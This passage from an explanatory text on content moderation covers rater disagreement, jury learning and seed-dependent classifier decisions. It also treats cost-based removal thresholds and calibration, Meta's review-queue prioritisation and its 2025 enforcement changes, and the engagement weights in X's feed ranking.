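Engineers can also train a model to predict each rater's answer separately and combine the answers later. This keeps more information than a soft label, but it doesn't automatically make the model better at hard cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared the approaches on HateXplain, a dataset whose raters sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. About 43% of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. Models trained on majority votes and on soft labels were both about 80% accurate on posts where raters had agreed and 58% accurate where they hadn't. The model of individual raters had a wider gap, 28 percentage points compared with 22 for the other two.

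Accuracy is scored against one right answer per post. When raters disagree, any single answer contradicts some of them, so even an ideal model would score lower on disputed posts. The models' confidence may be more informative. In errors on the boundary between hateful and offensive, the majority-vote model's confidence averaged 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model of individual raters. A platform could use that lower confidence to pick out posts for human review. Muhumuza and colleagues tried three further fixes, but none recovered the lost accuracy, and they concluded that researchers have to change how they collect the ratings.

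### Jury learning

If the raters disagree for good reasons, a platform has to decide whose judgement counts. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed a method that requires the operator to make this choice explicitly. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect ratings and ask each rater for characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
2. A model learns to predict each rater's score for a new comment from the text, the rater's past ratings and the rater's groups. It works much like a film recommendation system, which estimates one viewer's taste partly from the tastes of similar viewers.
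3. The operator fills the seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men, half of them conservative.
4. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the pool of raters, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The median jury's average is the verdict.

The operator can reserve seats for the people a comment targets, so that a comment about women goes to a jury with more women. The system can also report how many of the 100 juries would have decided differently and search for the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

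The team trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' survey, in which five people rated each of 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Its predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from individual differences, and a juror's demographic group is a fairly poor guide to their vote.

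In the main test, moderators from Discord and Reddit each designed a 12-person jury for an imaginary platform. Compared with the original pool of raters, which was 74% white, the 16 juries the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. On average, these juries' toxicity decisions differed from a conventional classifier's 14% of the time. The differences tended to be on more divisive comments, where two random raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

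This 2022 result probably overstates the effect of jury composition. The conventional classifier was a separately trained model, so some decisions would have changed even with a jury that matched the original pool of raters. Running the jury system with both the moderators' juries and a matching jury would have isolated the effect of composition.

Later researchers have worked on separating bad raters from dissenting ones. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduced a statistical model that jointly estimates how competent each rater is and where groups consistently give different answers. It can discount a rater who clicks at random without discounting a minority that sees a comment differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review this research and find a general shift from predicting a consensus to modelling disagreement, including the relationships between raters. They also find that most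 fairness evaluations only describe how a system treats different groups, without setting a standard for how it should treat them.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) treats each user's own judgement as the correct answer for that user, so there is no need to choose a jury. The system learns from the posts a user flags and hides similar ones, and it was up to 32% more accurate than filters that treat everyone alike. This approach suits content that mainly upsets the person who sees it, but it can't settle whether a platform should host a post that spreads a private address or organises an attack, because hiding such a post from its target doesn't protect them.

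### Who chooses the jury

One objection to jury learning is that it only moves the dispute to the jury's makeup. People who disagree about the comment on migrants will also disagree about how many targets of harassment should sit on the jury, especially once they know that one seat decides the outcome. Gordon and colleagues accept much of this. An operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and a platform might blame a jury for decisions it doesn't want to defend itself.

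"Jury Learning" argues that every classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever labeled the training data. Majority vote gives the largest group in that pool the most influence without anyone having to justify it. If a platform chooses the jury deliberately and publishes its make-up, users can see the choice and contest it. The paper compares contesting a jury's make-up to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side has removed jurors for reasons the law forbids. It also suggests that platforms let the public try different juries and see which decisions change.

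The reply shows that the usual method isn't neutral, and arguing once about a jury's make-up may be easier than arguing about thousands of posts. But in court a judge rules on disputes over the jury, and a platform has nobody in that role unless it appoints someone. Jury learning doesn't force a platform to publish anything either. Simulated juries may also seem less legitimate than real ones. In the survey by Martel and colleagues, the juries that matched experts in perceived legitimacy had discussed the case, which simulated jurors don't do. A platform can still use jury learning to find out which decisions depend on whose judgement counts. Mitchell Gordon, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that some people will always be unhappy with the result, and asked whether there is "a better way to think about whom you are making unhappy".

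### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Even if everyone accepted the labels, chance would still affect some decisions. Training usually starts from partly random values and uses the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed, so two models trained on the same labels will differ slightly. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a publicly available reference model. On 34% of test comments, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. With 16 versions of a second classifier, the figure was 24%.

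The paper exaggerates when it compares this to a judge who decides a third of cases by flipping a coin. Comparing more versions makes it more likely that at least two of them conflict on any given comment. Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of comments (6.9% for the second classifier), and where there was a conflict, on average only about one version in seven took the minority side. The rate for two versions is more relevant to a platform that retrains its classifier, and it still means that about one decision in twelve would change even though the policy, the labels and the average accuracy stayed the same. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary posts, because several of the test datasets consist of comments that researchers chose or wrote to be difficult.

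The versions conflicted more often on comments that had divided human raters, but they also conflicted on some that the raters had judged unanimously, so human disagreement can't be the only cause. The conflict rate also varied by the group attacked. Versions of the first classifier conflicted on 35% of anti-LGBTQ comments and about 30% of comments attacking women or men. Users can't know that an equally accurate model would have left their post up, so they can't raise it in an appeal. The platform can find out by training several versions and comparing their decisions. It can then take a majority vote or send the conflicting cases to human reviewers.

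### Sending split decisions to human reviewers

Differences in a model's output across random seeds can show that a decision is unstable, but they don't represent different values. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested a panel of five AI agents that all used GPT-5.4-Nano but were prompted each to prioritise a different concern: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

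The system then checks whether at least four agents agree on the decision and measures how similar the five justifications are. The researchers were most interested in comments where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. One such comment said that unnamed people had lost touch with reality and were "destroying everything we built". The agents all cited the degrading language and the political context. Those focused on harm and community norms chose to remove the comment, and those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. Human raters had also been sharply divided over it.

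On 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, the researchers tried to identify the quarter on which human raters had disagreed most. Their method reached an F1 of 0.59 and a ROC AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.50 and 0.66 for a method based only on how evenly the agents' votes split. Results with two other language models were similar. When all five agents received the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.50, so the improvement came from giving the agents different priorities.

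A platform would have trouble using this method as it stands. The agents split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, and sending all of those to reviewers would save little work. Sending only the 127 where they split but gave similar reasons would miss nearly half of the most disputed quarter of comments, even if all 127 belonged to it. Agreement among the agents didn't reliably indicate an easy case either. On the 41 comments where they agreed and gave similar reasons, which the method treats as candidates for automatic decisions, human disagreement averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 where they agreed for different reasons.

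The researchers also had no repeated ratings to separate stable disagreement from noise, so the method may select comments that merely confused people. The agents' written justifications may not be their real reasons. Agents built on one model may also share its blind spots. All the comments were in English and came from a single dataset. Dropping or replacing an agent changes which comments look disputed, so whoever writes the five prompts influences the results. No professional moderators took part, so nobody yet knows whether they would decide these comments better or more consistently than the panel.

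## Deciding what to remove: error costs, thresholds and the order of human review

A classifier estimates the probability that a post violates a policy, and the platform decides how high that probability must be before it removes the post. For a given classifier, raising this threshold means the platform removes fewer allowed posts (false positives) but leaves up more violating ones (false negatives). People disagree about which mistake is worse.

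### The removal rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post violates the policy, c_wrong the cost of a wrongful removal and c_miss the cost of a missed violation. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_wrong, because the post is allowed with probability 1 − *p*. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is *p* × c_miss. Removal is cheaper when

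(1 − *p*) × c_wrong < *p* × c_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this threshold for yes-or-no decisions. The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

Suppose Ana thinks a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, while Ben thinks a wrongful removal is nine times as bad. Ana's threshold for removal is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and Ben's is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If a post has a 0.7 probability of violating the policy, Ana calculates an expected loss of 0.3 from removing it and 0.7 from leaving it up, so she removes it. Ben calculates 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from removing it and the same 0.7 from leaving it up, so he keeps it. They will disagree about every post with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, even if they accept the same policy, labels and classifier.

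Many people might think that missing a death threat is nine times as bad as wrongly removing a post. Their threshold would be 0.1, so they would remove many posts that are probably allowed. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Error costs can also vary from post to post. A missed violation probably does more damage if more people see it. If the harm from a wrongful removal grows at the same rate, because more people lose the chance to see the post, the ratio of the two costs stays the same and so does the threshold. But if a wrongful removal mainly frustrates the person who posted, the threshold should fall as the audience grows.

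Ana and Ben may even need different classifiers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. On a platform where 50 of every 1,000 posts are harmful, OLMo would make about 120 mistakes per 1,000 posts and Qwen about 181, so OLMo is better if all mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen is better, because counting each miss as ten mistakes raises OLMo's total to 364 and Qwen's only to 220. Both models are small and about two years old, but the same choice arises with any two classifiers that make different mixes of mistakes.

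### What the probability means

The removal rule works only if the classifier's scores behave like probabilities. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, call a model calibrated when its predictions match how often the outcome occurs. Of the posts a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 80% violate the policy. If the classifier is overconfident, perhaps only 70% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are violations. Ben would remove them all, although his own view of the error costs requires a post to be at least 90% likely to violate the policy before he removes it.

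*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested the cost formula on a classifier for malicious edits, with a false positive costing from 1 to 50 times as much as a miss. The threshold with the lowest actual cost was always higher than the formula's, as expected from an overconfident classifier. When a false positive cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold was 1, which made the classifier useless.

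All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a constant *T* that engineers fit on labelled posts. For Llama-3.1-8B the best *T* was 9.0, which turns a reported 99% into about 62%. The correction reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it would change none of Ana's decisions, but Ben would keep many posts that he would have removed using the raw scores.

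A classifier that is calibrated on test posts can greatly overestimate the probability of a violation on a live platform, where violations are much rarer. Suppose half of the test posts are violations and the classifier gives a post a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where one post in 100 violates the policy, the odds for the same post are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This follows from a theorem in Elkan's paper, which assumes that violating posts look the same on the platform as in the test set, and that allowed posts do too.

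Scores can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose equal numbers of posts in two languages score 0.9, and 98% of them are violations in one language but 82% in the other. The average is 90%, so the classifier looks calibrated, but by Ben's standard the platform should keep the posts in the second language. Tax and colleagues' method finds groups whose scores are inaccurate and corrects those scores, and Meta uses it on hundreds of machine-learning models. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) cites a severe case of uneven errors from Facebook documents leaked in 2020. According to the documents, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time.

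Even a perfectly calibrated score is the probability that a post breaks the policy, not the probability that it does harm. When Meta began to let users call gay people mentally ill for being gay, the correct score for such a post fell to nearly zero, whatever its effect on readers. A post with a banned slur may score 0.99 even if it does no harm because nobody sees it. Harm enters the removal rule only through c_miss, which someone has to estimate separately. If the classifier learned from soft labels, a score of 0.7 may just reflect how reviewers split.

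### Removal, review or no action

A platform can also pay a person to look at the post. Suppose that a review costs c_rev and that reviewers are always right. A review is then worth its cost if it is cheaper than both automatic choices:

c_rev < *p* × c_miss

c_rev < (1 − *p*) × c_wrong

If a missed violation costs 1 and a review costs 0.3, Ana and Ben would treat posts as follows:

| | Leave up | Send to a reviewer | Remove automatically |
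|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1:1) | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| Ben (9:1) | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.97 | above 0.97 |

Reviewers now have to spend more time because Ben is more averse to wrongful removals. Without enough reviewers, the platform has to remove more posts automatically or leave more violations up.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, apply a similar rule to posts that a language model has already judged. A second model estimates the chance that the judgement is correct, and the system sends the post to a human reviewer if that chance is too low, given the costs of an error and of a review. They calculate the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. The rule assigns the same cost to every undetected error, so a platform that shared Ben's priorities would need two separate costs.

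Sending uncertain posts to human reviewers helps only if the classifier is less certain when it is wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half, but for OLMo it fell only from about 32% to 25%.

Platforms have used two thresholds like these for hate speech, according to Kayyali. Meta also automatically acts on close copies of content it has already found to violate its policies, which is efficient but risky. In an example from Meta (2022), changing two words makes a false health headline accurate, and a system that matches too loosely would remove the corrected version too.

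Reviewers can't look at everything in the middle range, so the order of the queue determines much of what they find. Meta prioritizes content for review using three separate factors, which are severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. It defines severity by how likely the content is to lead to harm, online or offline. Before Meta adopted these priorities, its reviewers spent most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were minor or clearly allowed.

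Reviewing posts in order of reach can save a lot of money. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that having people review enough tweets to cover 80% of hate speech in eight languages would cost between 2.8% and 16.6% of revenue, depending on how fast reviewers work and whether one or three of them check each tweet. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate speech would cost far less, because reviewers could concentrate on the tweets that attracted the most engagement. The drawback is that abuse with a small audience is reviewed last.

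### Meta's review queue in 2021

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, explain how Meta turned its priorities into a formula. In late 2021 about 15,000 reviewers were checking more than two million pieces of content a day. The system's objective was to maximise the total Integrity Value of the content they reviewed:

Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

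Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation and zero to allowed content. It predicts future views from how similar posts by similar users have spread. The constant gives some priority to severe violations that few people will see. Without it, a threat with no expected audience would have a value of zero.

Before a review, the system has to predict severity. Meta had many risk models for this, built by different teams. Some were trained classifiers and others simple rules that looked for certain phrases, and their scores had no common scale. Meta had first given each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time. It then ranked all posts with a single model, called WPIE, which was better overall but less precise on some types of violation than the specialised models, and slow to pick up new trends. The 2021 system returned to the specialised models and learned how much to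 trust each one:

1. Each risk model *i* gives the post a score, *x*ᵢ.
2. The system multiplies the score by a number, *β*ᵢ, that converts it into a predicted severity. It learns this number from reviewers' recent decisions, separately for each range of scores.
3. It adds a bonus, *u*ᵢ, to the multiplier. The bonus is larger if reviewers have checked few posts in that model's range of scores.
4. It takes the highest result from any of the models as the post's predicted severity:

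predicted severity = max of (*β*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ) × *x*ᵢ

5. When a reviewer has judged the post, the system updates its multipliers and bonuses, which it does every five minutes. Older decisions count for less.

The bonus exists because Meta only learns how severe a post is if somebody reviews it. If the system always picked the posts with the highest predicted severity, Meta might never find out that a neglected risk model had become useful. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to try several slot machines to find out which pays best.

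The method also let Meta add new risk models quickly. After the 2021 European football championship final, users posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Meta wrote a rule that flagged posts combining those emojis with talk of football. The bandit could then learn from reviewers' decisions how reliable the rule was, and reduce the rule's influence when the trend passed.

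The system puts the posts whose Integrity Value is changing fastest at the front of the queue, because a delay matters most for them. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) adds that Meta had many queues and assigned each reviewer to one that suited their skills, such as the languages they spoke. The ranking within a queue also accounted for how long a review would take.

Meta tested the bandit against WPIE from 9 to 20 August 2021 in markets including Indonesia, Germany and North America. It dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by WPIE. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit increased Integrity Value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Meta estimated that WPIE would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit, or roughly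 an hour a week from each of the 15,000 reviewers.

The interval includes both almost no improvement and a gain of a quarter. The test also measured success with the same quantity that Meta built the system to increase. The result is good evidence that the bandit found more of what Meta considered severe and widely seen, but it doesn't show how much less harm users suffered. With different severity weights, the same reviews could have produced a larger or smaller gain.

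### How one weight reorders the queue

Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of three waiting posts. The posts are equally likely to be violations, so likelihood doesn't affect their order. For simplicity, the queue ranks them directly by Integrity Value. The weights and the constant are invented.

| Post | Predicted views | Severity weight | Value with a constant of 5,000 | Value if the insult's weight is 3 | Value if the constant is 1,000 |
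|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to kill a shopkeeper | 1,000 | 10 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Nude photograph | 50,000 | 1 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 51,000 |
| Insult to a religious minority | 20,000 | 2 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 42,000 |

The order of review can change even when the posts, the policy and the classifier stay the same. With the original numbers, the reviewer sees the threat first. Raising the insult's weight from 2 to 3 moves the insult from last place to first. If the weights keep their original values but the constant falls to 1,000, the nude photograph comes first and the threat comes last.

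If a threat has a weight of 10 and an insult a weight of 2, one view of the threat counts as much as five views of the insult. Researchers could help set that ratio, for example by measuring how often threats and insults lead to violence, but they could not determine how many people's discomfort at an unwanted nude photograph equals one believer's humiliation. People who disagree about that will want different weights, and so will send reviewers to different posts.

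How large the constant should be also depends on who is thought to suffer the harm, and people disagree about that. A death threat frightens the shopkeeper even if nobody else sees it, which is a reason for a large constant. Someone who worries mainly that hateful posts will persuade onlookers would prefer a small one, since a post can't persuade people who never see it. Avadhanula and colleagues give neither the severity weights nor the constant. They write only that Meta tuned the constant to "sufficiently prioritize" severe content that isn't viral, and what is sufficient depends on these judgements about who is harmed.

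A platform that leaves the weights out is still choosing them, because every violation then gets a weight of one. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) designs a review queue to minimise views of violating posts, which it calls a typical objective for social media. Under that objective, a view of the nude photograph counts as much as a view of the death threat.

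Integrity Value also doesn't count the harm from wrongful removals. Meta deals with some of these through a separate system called cross-check, which gives certain posts another review before Meta acts on them. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, cross-check ranks posts by the risk of a mistaken removal, taking into account how likely a mistake is, how many people the post would reach, how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty is and who posted it.

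In October 2021, about 660,000 users and organisations were also on lists that entitled them to extra review. The lists included human rights defenders and political dissidents, whom opponents may try to silence through mass reporting, and valuable advertisers, whom Meta listed partly "to protect revenue". Cross-check applies the same content rules to everyone, but in effect it sets a higher c_wrong for some people than for others.

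### Language models in the review queue

The bandit paper describes Meta's system as of 2021, and Meta has since begun to hand much of the reviewing to language models. By early 2025 it was using them to take posts out of the review queue when their confidence that a post was allowed was very high. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move to more advanced models over the next few years and reduce human review wherever models could do the work.

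Meta (2026) said in March that it would rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta reported that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also covered languages spoken by 98% of people online.

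According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, language models have replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It disputes that the aim is to save money and says the models are more accurate. The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

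Using a cheap model for review lowers c_rev in the removal rule. A platform can then check many more of its uncertain posts, and their order matters less because fewer of them wait. But the second model helps only if it corrects the first classifier's mistakes, and two models trained on similar labels may make the same mistakes. Someone still has to decide how certain the second model must be before it removes a post, and the disagreement between Ana and Ben applies to that decision too.

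### Meta's enforcement change in January 2025

When Meta rewrote its hate speech policy, it also changed how it enforces its rules. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that Meta's filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal content and high-severity violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

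Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes changes the company made to content removal in the United States. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked to improve them, gave some classifiers more information and raised removal thresholds. In some cases it required several layers of review before removal. FIRE wrote that every removal would need multiple human reviewers to agree, which goes further than Meta's account.

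If the scores are calibrated, the platform can easily calculate the effect of a higher threshold. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.8 and another 1,000 score 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 removes all 2,000, of which 1,750 are violations and 250 are allowed. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the higher-scoring 1,000, of which 950 are violations and 50 are allowed. The higher threshold avoids 200 wrongful removals but leaves up 800 more violations. Ben would accept four more violations for each wrongful removal avoided, but Ana would not.

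Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies four to nine correct removals for each wrongful one. The systems it turned off presumably had a higher error rate than this average, so turning them off would have lost fewer correct removals for each mistake avoided. Neither Zuckerberg's speech nor the quarterly report gives the old or new thresholds, so outsiders can't calculate how many missed violations Meta was prepared to accept.

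Unlike a higher threshold, narrower scanning means that a lesser violation now stays up until a user complains, however certain a classifier might be. A complaint shows that the post bothered somebody, but members of a group who share a prejudice have little reason to report each other, and the people they insult may never see the posts. Two months before the announcement, Meta still explained on its page about review priorities that relying on reports had wasted reviewers' time on minor and clearly allowed posts. Meta kept one exception for teenagers, from whom it still proactively hides bullying and some other harmful content.

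Supporters of the change emphasised the mistakes, as Zuckerberg had. FIRE argued that automated flagging will always produce false positives. EFF also welcomed Meta's recognition that automation had caused many mistakes, including reportedly heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would lighten the restrictions for everyone, and not only on disputed topics in American politics. If Meta does, a higher threshold could protect posts like the drag performer's, even though the new policy wording permits more insults against the same people.

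Opponents worried more about what Meta would miss. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence, a figure it projected from Meta's announcement. Kayyali called reliance on user reports anachronistic and argued that abandoning automation entirely, which Meta did not do, would be a dangerous experiment for large platforms.

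Meta later reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of most violations barely changed. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the effort to reduce mistakes. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Beirut, doubts that the stable figures reflect what is happening on the platforms, because Meta changed its definition of hate speech at the same time. An insult that the new policy permits no longer counts as a missed violation.

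Raising the threshold also does little to spread mistakes more evenly across users. Kayyali considers it very unlikely that Meta's errors fall equally on all users, since companies designed these tools largely around users in the United States. If a classifier is overconfident in Arabic, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in every language will save some Arabic posts, but a larger share of removals will still be mistakes in Arabic than in other languages. To hold Arabic to the same standard as other languages, Meta would have to correct the Arabic scores or set a separate threshold for them.

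## How a feed ranking score combines engagement and harm

A post that stays up still has to compete for a place in each user's feed. When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts and uses their scores to choose about 35 to show, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of X's code. Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) writes that major platforms usually use a model to predict how the user will react to each post, then combine the predictions into one number with a formula. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score had the same form.

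### The formula

For one user and one post, let *p*ᵢ be the predicted probability that the user takes action *i*, such as liking the post or replying to it. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight the platform gives that action. Let *h* be the predicted harm, for example a classifier's probability that the post violates a policy, and let *λ* be the weight on harm. Then

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − *λh*

where Σ means adding up over all the actions. Instead of subtracting, a platform can multiply the sum by a number below 1 when the predicted harm is high.

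The platform can check its predictions against what users later do and what reviewers later decide, but it can't check the weights this way. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes predicting reactions as forecasting and weighting them as a judgement by the platform.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post A is a photograph of a flooded street. Post B blames the flood on a religious minority and will probably start an argument.

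| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Engagement | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Predicted harm, *h* | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Score if *λ* = 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Score if *λ* = 3 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Score if harm above 0.1 halves engagement | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Post B comes first on engagement alone and when *λ* is 1, but the photograph comes first when *λ* is 3. The order changes at *λ* = 2, where the harm of showing someone a violating post equals the benefit of two likes. As with severity weights in a review queue, people who disagree about how bad post B is will want different values of *λ*.

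Halving lowers the scores of popular posts more than subtraction does. If post B's engagement doubled to 1.00, halving would lower its score by 0.50, while subtraction with *λ* = 3 would still lower it by 0.33. Post B would rank above the photograph either way, because enough engagement can outweigh either penalty.

### Twitter's weights in 2023

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. It kept the weights outside the code because it changed them often, but published them separately. Narayanan wrote that no major platform had done this before. The table compares the 2023 weights with those X published in August 2026. The 2023 weights come from Li and Gao and from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and the 2026 weights come from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). A dash means these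 lists give no separate weight.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" (in 2023, negative feedback generally) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

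Sources disagree on how much a reply counted in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, said a reply was worth 27 retweets, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) repeated the figure. By the weights in the table, a reply is worth 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes. The higher figure may come from confusing retweets with likes, but Twitter also updated its file once soon after the release, so the figure may have been correct under the original weights.

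X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be very large to affect the score noticeably. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like term adds 0.05 to the score and the report term subtracts about 0.023. After the 2026 release, many people divided the two weights (234 / 0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct them.

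Adding the terms together lets one reaction make up for the lack of another, whatever the weights. Li and Gao argue that this helps misinformation, which tends to attract quick likes and reposts. They compared posts about the 2024 American election that had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. In a simulation of the 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back a post's score until the system predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage without lowering overall engagement.

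The simulation treats a reply as a sign of thought, but people also reply in anger, as they might to post B. X has begun to label posts written to attract replies. Mick, an X user who reads each code release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X describes the label as excluding predicted replies from such a post's score. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code.

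### What X has published since January 2026

X released the code of a new ranking system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Its main component is a transformer (the type of neural network used in chatbots) adapted from X's language model Grok. The transformer uses a person's past likes, replies and other actions to predict how they will react to each new post.

X (2026) lists 15 predicted actions in the documentation for its update of 15 May. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, following the author or lingering on the post. The other four, clicking "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, have negative weights. People still set the weights, although X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May code, and by August the model was making about sixty predictions per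 post.

In January, X withheld the weights "for security reasons", along with the trained model and its training data. Outsiders could read the formula but couldn't calculate a real score. The May update added a miniature trained model with two layers. In August, X published the weights, the code it uses to train and run the production model, many of its visibility filters, and synthetic data for experiments. Outsiders can now use the real weights, but without users' histories they can't reproduce the production model's predictions. Narayanan argued in 2023 that releasing such models or data would violate users' privacy.

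The published numbers may also differ from those in use. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version of the older system that X released in 2025. They found 13 places where the working code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X could also override some of the code's default settings in production. The August 2026 release covers more of the system, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

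X also keeps changing the weights. By early December 2026, according to Mick, the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, but it grew relative to the weight on copying a link, which stayed at 20. Because the order of the feed depends on the ratios between weights, a single weight is little evidence of how much a platform cares about unwanted posts.

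### Whose reaction counts

X's weighted sum includes harm only through the viewer's predicted reactions, so it has no separate term for harm to other people. Suppose a typical user has a 0.05% chance of reporting post B, which lowers its score by 0.117. For a user who shares the prejudice, the chance may be close to zero, so the score drops by almost nothing. The post therefore ranks lower for people who would object to it and stays near the top for people it might persuade. This suits a platform that mainly wants to avoid upsetting viewers, but not one that wants to keep hatred from spreading among people who enjoy it.

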